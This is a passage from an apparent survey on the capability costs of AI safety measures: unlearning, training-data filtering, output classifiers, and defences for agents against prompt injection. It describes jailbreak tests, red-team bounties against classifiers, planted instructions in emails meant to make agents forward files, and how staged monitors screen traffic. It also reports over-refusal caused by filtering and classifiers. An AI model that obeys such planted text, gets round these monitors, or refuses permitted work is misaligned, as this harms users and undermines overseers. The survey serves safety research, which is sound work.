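Multiple-choice tests don't show how an unlearned model answers open questions. Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, on a version of Yi-34B unlearned with RMU. GCG broke through the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one chip. That is a good sign for safety, although the team tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. However, a legitimate user whose harmless question strays near the topic could also get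 gibberish. Easley and Farquhar also found that models unlearned with RMU often answered in nonsense, such as long strings of repeated small words.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many methods have this effect. Training that lowers the probability of a particular answer doesn't specify a replacement, so the probability can move to any other words. Filters that intercept sensitive requests without changing the model give readable replies, but the knowledge stays in the model, where an attacker can extract it. The paper combines the two approaches in a method that removes the model's confident answers to hazardous questions, then detects the missing confidence when a user asks such a question and has the model refuse.

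To measure confidence they use a quantity called free energy:

energy = −log(sum over all words of e^score)

where the score is the number a model gives each possible next word before converting the scores to probabilities. Take a model with two words to choose from. If their scores are 10 and 2, the energy is about −10, and if both are 1, it is about −1.7. Lower energy suggests that the model has an answer ready. The measure can mislead, because scores of 10 and 10 give an energy of −10.7 although the model has no preference at all. Yang and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models, which combine WMDP with two other benchmarks and so do not show how much general ability the models lost.

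Unlearned models can also become worse at taking correction. Pan and Wang had models answer WMDP biology questions, told them when an answer was wrong, and asked them to try again. The original Llama-3-8B changed 99.8% of its wrong answers, while the version unlearned with RMU changed 17.6%. For Zephyr-7B, the share fell from 97.5% to 33.2%. Most versions unlearned with two other methods still changed their answers readily, but they also recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge during the conversation. Stronger unlearning reduced both this recovery and the models' response to correction, which Pan and Wang interpret as growing rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

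Pan and Wang found that after a conversation had touched on the forgotten material, models unlearned with RMU could also give markedly worse answers to later questions. A biology student might trigger this by accident with a single question, but the standard tests cannot detect it because they pose each question separately.

Unlearned knowledge also often returns after brief further training. Li and colleagues found this for cybersecurity, and several later studies cited by Pan and Wang confirm it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, unlearning may therefore provide little protection despite the lost capability in virology and computer security. This is one reason to consider keeping hazardous material out of the training data.

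## Removing hazardous material before training

Data filtering removes hazardous text from the pretraining data so that the model never learns from it. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after people download them.

Filtering can reduce capability because harmless text often resembles hazardous text, so a filter that catches nearly all of the hazardous text will also discard some harmless text. The decision about what to filter is also made early and is expensive to change. A developer who later decides that the filter removed too much has to train the model on the missing text, and one who decides that it removed too little may have to restart training.

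### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured these costs in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning the knowledge needed to answer the biology questions in WMDP.

The filter starts with a keyword list. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read about 15,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They dropped terms that are also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A text search then looks for these terms in every document, and documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. This cleared 91.6% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

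A classifier can then check the documents that the search flags. The team trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous. The classifier removes any document with an estimated probability above about 1%.

Building and running the whole filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

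Filtering with the keyword list alone takes less compute but is much less precise. On a test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In the real pretraining data, it flagged 8.4% of documents, while the classifier removed 0.94% when set to remove only those it rated more likely than not to be hazardous. By that standard, about eight in nine of the flagged documents were harmless. The list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

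### Scores with and without the filter

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instruction-following examples. The filtered models trained twice on a little of the text left after filtering, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The team found that WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so they dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, as a reply to the question, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

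The general tests were MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). All figures are percentages:

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
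| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

When the options are hidden, the filtered models do no better than guessing. When the options are shown, their scores exceed 25% by about half as much as the unfiltered model's does, possibly because the options still contain clues.

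The general scores show no consistent loss. The keyword list alone lowers MMLU by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier for the last stage of training reduces the loss to 0.1 points. The 7-point gain on Lambada is probably not real, because what appears to be the same unfiltered model scores 51.9% on Lambada and 45.7% on MMLU elsewhere in the paper. If two measurements of one model on the same test can differ that much, these tests could easily miss a loss of about a point.

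The team's claim of no observed loss applies only to abilities unrelated to biology. They tested school and college biology separately, as harmless knowledge a model should keep, but left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. Filtering is most likely to harm performance in those subjects, as unlearning did in virology.

The models are also weak for their size. The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Filtering might reduce a stronger model's capabilities more, because that model would otherwise learn more advanced biology.

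### Retraining, and facts supplied in the prompt

To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining, such as circuit breakers. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored much of the hazardous knowledge that circuit breakers had suppressed, but it did not add any to the filtered models.

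The team does not consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. Their attack used the 24,453 papers that specialists had gathered for WMDP, and an attacker would have to assemble a similar collection.

An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Models with circuit breakers resisted answering even then, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

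Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its pretraining data. It was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful compliance than an unfiltered model, and more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. They suggest that harmful behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can learn it from ordinary text, whereas detailed knowledge of virology comes from a small number of documents.

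### Filtering words instead of documents

Much of the harmless text that a filter discards is in the same documents as the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject the model should still learn. Their document classifier marked 18% of the training documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents would discard as much harmless text as medical text. Many of the remaining documents also contained a few medical tokens, which a document filter would let through.

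They therefore trained a classifier to label each token, and compared two ways of using the labels. Suppose the classifier marks "caught typhoid" as medical in the sentence "The bakery closed after its owner caught typhoid". With loss masking, the model still reads those words, but training does not reward it for predicting them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something about typhoid from seeing the word in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

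To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering.

After filtering, their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored close to chance on two medical exams. Scores on non-science subjects, and on science subjects outside biology and medicine, did not change. The paper calls the loss in biology slight in one passage and not noticeable in another. Some loss is likely, because the definition of medicine included human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics, which are also parts of biology.

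When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the model trained on filtered documents also refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often than before. A developer who measured only exam scores after pretraining would miss the over-refusal caused by document filtering, because it appears only after later safety training.

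### Measuring the loss as a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If the filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute and an unfiltered one would match it with 10, the slowdown is 100.

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000, meaning the model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown with document filtering was about 30. The 7,000 figure is uncertain. The models in the study span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest unfiltered model.

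Filtering is meant to cause a large slowdown on medical text, but not on biology or general text. A developer needs to measure both the intended and unintended slowdowns, because a filter that removed half of all web text would also cause a large slowdown on medical text.

The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Prediction errors on medical text fell more slowly with added compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. In simplified form:

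unfiltered loss = k × C^(−a)

filtered loss = k × C^(−b), where b is smaller than a

C is compute and k is a constant. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one when it uses C^(b/a) units, so

slowdown = C ÷ C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, the slowdown is the square root of C, so a filtered model trained with 100 units has a slowdown of 10, and one trained with 10,000 units has a slowdown of 100. The slowdown probably grows because larger models train on more text. An unfiltered model sees more medical text as it grows, while a filtered one sees only what the classifier missed.

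The trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from material in its prompt. Their largest model is tiny by current standards.

Scale also helps preserve the abilities a developer wants to keep. In the experiments, more aggressive filtering lowered performance across the board, but larger models came closer to combining poor medical knowledge with good general ability. A large model can learn general skills from the remaining text. Using more compute can therefore offset some of the capability lost when a crude filter discards harmless text.

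The best token classifier still mislabelled about 11% of tokens, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues extended in 2025, leaves the hazardous text in the training data. The developer reserves some of the network's parameters for it. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. After training, the developer deletes those parameters, which should remove the hazardous knowledge.

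Suppose a network has four weights and the developer reserves the last one for hazardous material. A hazardous passage gives the gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4). Ordinary training would change all four weights. Gradient routing replaces the gradient with (0, 0, 0, 0.4), so only the last weight changes. Setting that weight to zero after training removes whatever the passage taught.

Rathi and Radford note that such methods may tolerate bad labels better than filtering does, because once a model starts storing a subject in the reserved part, unlabelled text on that subject should tend to be processed there too. One training run also produces both a full model and one without the reserved part, whereas filtering would need a second run or further training.

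The capability loss depends on what else the reserved weights have learned. If general biology relies on the same weights as dangerous virology, deleting them damages both. UUE has the same limit. The trimmed model is also smaller than the network the developer paid to train, because it lacks the reserved weights.

Lee and colleagues (2025) instead applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new model to copy its answers. The copy could match a model trained only on harmless text, and the hazardous knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning alone. But the method requires a second training run, and the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters.

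### The cost to people who need the knowledge

A filtered model may not recognise the gap in its knowledge. Rathi and Radford asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, but the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained on filtered documents, when asked how a cold differs from Covid, gave different outdoor temperatures for each. Models this small make many mistakes even without filtering, but a confident wrong answer could do more harm than a refusal. Refusal training, which worked after token removal, is one remedy.

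Clinicians and vaccine researchers would notice the missing knowledge most. Developers remove some of it deliberately because it is dual-use, and restoring that part would require deciding who may have access to it. A keyword filter also removes general immunology unintentionally, when a paper mentions two terms on its list. A better classifier can reduce this unintended loss without weakening the protection.

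Because a filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge and give only trusted users access. A trusted virologist would then get useful answers without the company making the same knowledge available to everyone. This works less well for an open-weight model, because anyone who obtains the relevant papers can add them to the prompt.

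Rathi and Radford, like Li and colleagues, propose giving trusted users a separate, fully capable model. Because filtering has most of its effect early in training, a developer with the original data could add the missing subject back with fairly little compute, though an attacker would still need a lot. Neither arrangement helps legitimate users who need to run a model on their own computers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

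In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hazardous material from the training of a much larger model. The model's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. According to a Reuters story, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

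Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which provides the matched baseline that most such announcements lack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
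| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, doubling the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, it would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain.

One reason may be that the filtering came late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used much more reinforcement learning. If so, the cuts could not remove what the base had already learned about software flaws. Much of the skill may also come from general coding ability, which Moonshot kept on purpose. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run it and revise its approach after each failure has most of what it needs to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage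 of a flaw. Hacking may therefore be harder to filter out than virology, which depends more on particular facts.

Moonshot intended the 9.5-point drop, but it is a loss for defenders. Security teams write exploits to find out which flaws in their own software are dangerous and which can wait. On tasks like those in the test, a team using the released model would fail on 19 flaws in every 100 instead of 9 or 10. A team could switch to DeepSeek's model, the best open rival on this test, and lose less than 5 points compared with the uncut Kimi. Attackers could do the same, so the cuts do little to restrict what they can already download.

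Any unintended loss would show up in ordinary programming or in finding and repairing software flaws. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the model's strengths. These results show that the model is still very capable, but they compare it with rival models. Measuring the unintended loss would take Terminal-Bench scores for a version trained on the uncut data, and a test of repairing flaws for both versions.

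Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems. The cuts could weaken that benefit, depending on which steps of the work they affected. ExploitBench measures in how many tasks a model reaches each stage of building an exploit. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, used it to test K3. Running it on both versions of K3.1 Pro could show whether the cuts mainly affected the final stages, which matter most to attackers, or also the earlier work of understanding a flaw, which defenders must do before fixing it.

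## Safeguards outside the model

Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi's training because it planned to publish the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can instead add a safeguard outside the model without changing the weights. The model keeps its knowledge and skills, but the safeguard can require extra compute, slow answers, refuse requests or leave tasks unfinished. Open-weight models gain little from this approach, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the safeguard.

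### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. They stop the exchange when they detect dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how they were trained from a list of written rules, called a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances.

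A language model without safety training uses these rules to write sample requests and answers of both kinds. The team translates and rewords the samples to produce more of them, adds ordinary harmless text, and fine-tunes the classifiers on the result. The team can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without retraining Claude.

One classifier checks each request, and a second checks the answer as Claude writes it, estimating after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Users can read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for the finished text to be checked.

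The threshold has a large effect on how much traffic the system refuses. Anthropic set the first prototype to be very strict, and it refused about 44% of real traffic. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude. The success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to less than 5%.

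The prototype went through thousands of hours of human testing, but the low refusal rate comes from a different system, which covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the same method refused about 1.74% of harmless traffic, more than four times the low rate.

Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. If one conversation in 50 concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals occurred there, an average rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing an additional 19% of chemistry conversations.

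### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with a new classifier that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, and human testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

They then cut the compute with staged screening, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and an expensive one checks only what the first finds suspicious. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in pictures, in which a cheap first layer quickly rejected most of the negative cases. The average cost of screening an exchange is

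average cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In Anthropic's first staged system, the second check used about three times as much compute as the first, and about 10% of traffic reached it. If the first check uses 1 unit, the average is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units. Running the second check on all traffic would use 3 units, so staging saves more than half. The measured reduction from the earlier classifier was larger, at 5.4 times, because newer models and faster software had also reduced the compute needed for the second check.

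Running the checks in stages also allows the first one to raise many false alarms. It flagged about a tenth of all traffic, but the complete system refused only 0.036%.

The latest system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that Claude already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, for example, that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The first check therefore adds almost no compute. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is 0 + 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. That is about an eighth of the 1.3 units above, which matches the eightfold reduction that the team reports.

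| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The latest system adds less than 1% to the compute for running Claude, assuming the older pair of classifiers added about 23.7%, as in the 2025 study. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different classifiers to protect different models.

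Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own version of the older design. They compare it with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which suggests a sevenfold reduction but is not a like-for-like comparison. The latest system refuses slightly more than the two before it, and the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

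The gain in protection is less certain than the saving in compute. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair in 695,000 attempts, and one in the latest system in 198,000. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts. Finding only one is encouraging, but luck could explain part of the difference.

### Separating commands from data

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by sending email, booking hotels or paying bills. It also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, which can contain planted instructions, for example to forward the user's files. Language models do not reliably distinguish such text from their user's instructions. *AgentDojo*, a widely used test of defences against this attack, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases in which the agent comes across a planted instruction while it works.

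CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, stops planted instructions from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and it writes a complete program before anything opens an outside document. If the user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes, the program looks roughly like this:

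notes = read_file("meeting notes")

summary = second_model("Summarise this", notes)

send_message(to "Julie", summary)

The second model reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain an order to email the payroll to a stranger, the order might spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each tool call. A rule might block private data from reaching anyone not allowed to read it.

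### Tasks that secure agents leave unfinished

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo, including a new system of their own called Kairos. The detector in their comparison is a classifier that looks for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads, and Progent limits the agent's use of tools according to rules that a language model derives from the task. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent, in percentages:

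| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Detector | 40.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 |
| Progent | 78.2 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 40.7 | 0.2 |
| Kairos | 85.1 | 69.5 | 2.7 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, the share of tasks completed fell similarly, from 87.0% to 40.4%. In another rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59.

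The detector lost about as many tasks as CaMeL, although Anthropic's classifiers block only a tiny share of traffic. Perhaps weapons questions are easier to recognise because they are rare and distinctive, whereas ordinary emails and documents are full of instructions.

Some of CaMeL's losses occur because it plans before seeing any tool output. If the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the planner cannot write the steps because it has not seen the list. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their own tests to this problem. The planner must also write code to handle each tool's output in advance, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo does not supply these descriptions, and the team had to add them.

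The security rules can reduce task completion as much as the planning does. *SPA* (2026) presents another system that plans first, which completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks with its rules on data switched off and 29.0% with them on. With the rules on, about 53% of runs stopped because a rule rejected the plan, usually for passing something the agent had read to a tool that required trusted input. The rules provided little benefit against the benchmark's attacks, since only four of 949 attempts succeeded without them and none did with them. They might help more against attacks the benchmark leaves out.

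Early planning lowers performance less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with its security rules switched off on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks carried out by a team of agents. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Extending the protection to the messages between agents lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

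### Narrowing the gap

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that comparing defended agents with an undefended one is unfair. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions, while the undefended agents in these tests act without asking. The team therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes without human approval.

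With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask a person before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing to ask. FIDES, a design related to CaMeL that asks only when an action would break a rule, completed 50.1%. Prudentia, built by the team that ran the comparison, completed 59.1% because its planner knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them.

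Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. On the newer o4-mini, with unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 37. A secure design therefore saves staff time at a company that would otherwise require approval for every important action, but it still completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent allowed to run freely.

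*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) relaxes the requirement to plan everything in advance. Its agent writes programs in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler can check security rules before a program runs. If a program breaks a rule, the agent receives the error and tries again. After reading some data, a program can also start another, which must follow rules at least as strict. The system completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL with a range of models.

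Kairos narrows the gap furthest in these tests, by postponing decisions about doubtful actions. The agent works as usual inside a sealed virtual machine, while a monitor intercepts every file change and network request. The monitor allows actions whose important details come from a trusted source, such as an address in the user's request, and holds most of the others. The agent then continues on a private copy of its files, as if the held action had gone through. A second language model later examines the held action and what the agent did next, then releases or cancels the action.

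A stricter version of Kairos, which refused everything the monitor could not approve alone, completed 42.7% of the tasks and stopped about as many attacks as the full version. Postponing decisions and consulting the second model therefore recovered almost all of the lost tasks. Kairos's 2.4-point lead over the undefended agent is probably due to chance, because the team ran each setup once on 97 tasks. The benchmark simulates its tools, so the team connected Kairos to it through an adapter instead of testing the virtual machine itself.

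Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that fail. Kairos scores 85.1 × 0.973 = 82.8 and CaMeL 38.0 × 0.998 = 37.9. The undefended agent scores 43.8, higher than CaMeL, although it carried out nearly half of the planted instructions. The formula gives equal weight to usefulness and security. A bank would probably accept many unfinished tasks to prevent one fraudulent payment, so it might prefer CaMeL, whose planner never receives the untrusted text. In Kairos, the second model does receive it and can make mistakes.

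All these designs have more trouble when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced 60 such open-ended tasks and reports that GPT-4o agents with defences completed far fewer of them than the undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test on these tasks because it fixes its program at the start. Without an attack, Kairos completed 51.7% of them, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos was still holding.

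Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking face the same difficulty at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write instructions in advance for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

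## Must safety cost capability? General arguments

Measuring particular methods cannot settle whether safety must reduce capability, because a better method may always appear. Some researchers have therefore made general arguments, based on the meaning of alignment or the mathematics of how networks store what they learn.

### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, published soon after OpenAI released o1, builds on Bai and colleagues' remark that "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". If a large model can learn good behaviour the way it learns translation, alignment training need not displace other abilities, and it may bring out some that the raw model seldom shows. The essay's main example is GPT-4, which is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the version without alignment training.

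The writers claim that some techniques move the whole frontier outward, but they accept that trade-offs would remain. Suppose a model starts at 50 points for safety and 60 for capability, and a new technique lets the developer choose between 80 for safety and 75 for capability, or 90 and 70. Both options beat the starting point, so the tax is negative, but the safer one is still 5 points less capable than the other.

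One reader objected that this credits safety with gains that come from rewarding helpfulness. People who rate answers for RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reader doubted that a model would lose any capability if they rewarded helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues' results support the objection, since workers who judged only helpfulness preferred models trained only for helpfulness. The writers replied that helpfulness and harmlessness are inseparable in a technique like RLHF, and that refusals are a small part of what it changes. That is a fair defence of RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't address the capability lost to harmlessness training.

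Another reader pointed out that money spent on a safety technique could have gone to ordinary training. If the technique raises a model's score by 2 points and ordinary training would have raised it by 5 for the same money, the developer has given up 3 points. The writers answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities, but they gave no figures.

The reader's more theoretical objection was that a future agent that consistently pursues a goal must be worse at achieving it if it also has to serve someone else's. The writers would build other people's interests into the agent's own goal, and they suspect that social skills may depend on this. The objection is sound for an agent that already pursues its goal as well as possible, because an extra constraint can't improve the best available plan. Today's models are nowhere near that point, and training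 that adds a constraint can also teach them something useful.

The essay's other main example now looks less convincing. The essay cites o1's fourfold improvement on a hard jailbreak test as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. A reader noted that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. Yong and Bach later found that reasoning training made many open models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

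### Which safety scores rise with capability

If alignment is one more capability, more capable models should score better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for 26 chat models of that time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. It used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on twelve capability benchmarks on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation in the scores and served as each model's capability score.

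They then measured how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, it is 0.8. For vision models, accuracy on ImageNet served as the capability score. In these results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

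| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising difficult photographs | ImageNet-A | 0.98 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Satisfying users in conversation | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting GCG jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.28 |
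| Resisting altered pictures | PGD on ImageNet | −0.42 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four rows are practically capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this to be true of around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

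MT-Bench appears here as a test of alignment, but most studies of the alignment tax use it to measure capability. If alignment means giving people the answers they prefer, the tax is negative almost by definition, because people prefer competent answers. The tests in the lower rows are closer to what most people mean by safety, and on those the more capable models did no better, and sometimes worse.

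Measuring a safety tax requires comparing one model with and without a safety measure. Ren and colleagues compared different models, so these correlations do not measure a tax. A developer could make a highly capable model resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of capability even if most developers of capable models had not tried to.

### Later comparisons across models

Newer studies have similar findings but show that small samples can easily mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Across seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02.

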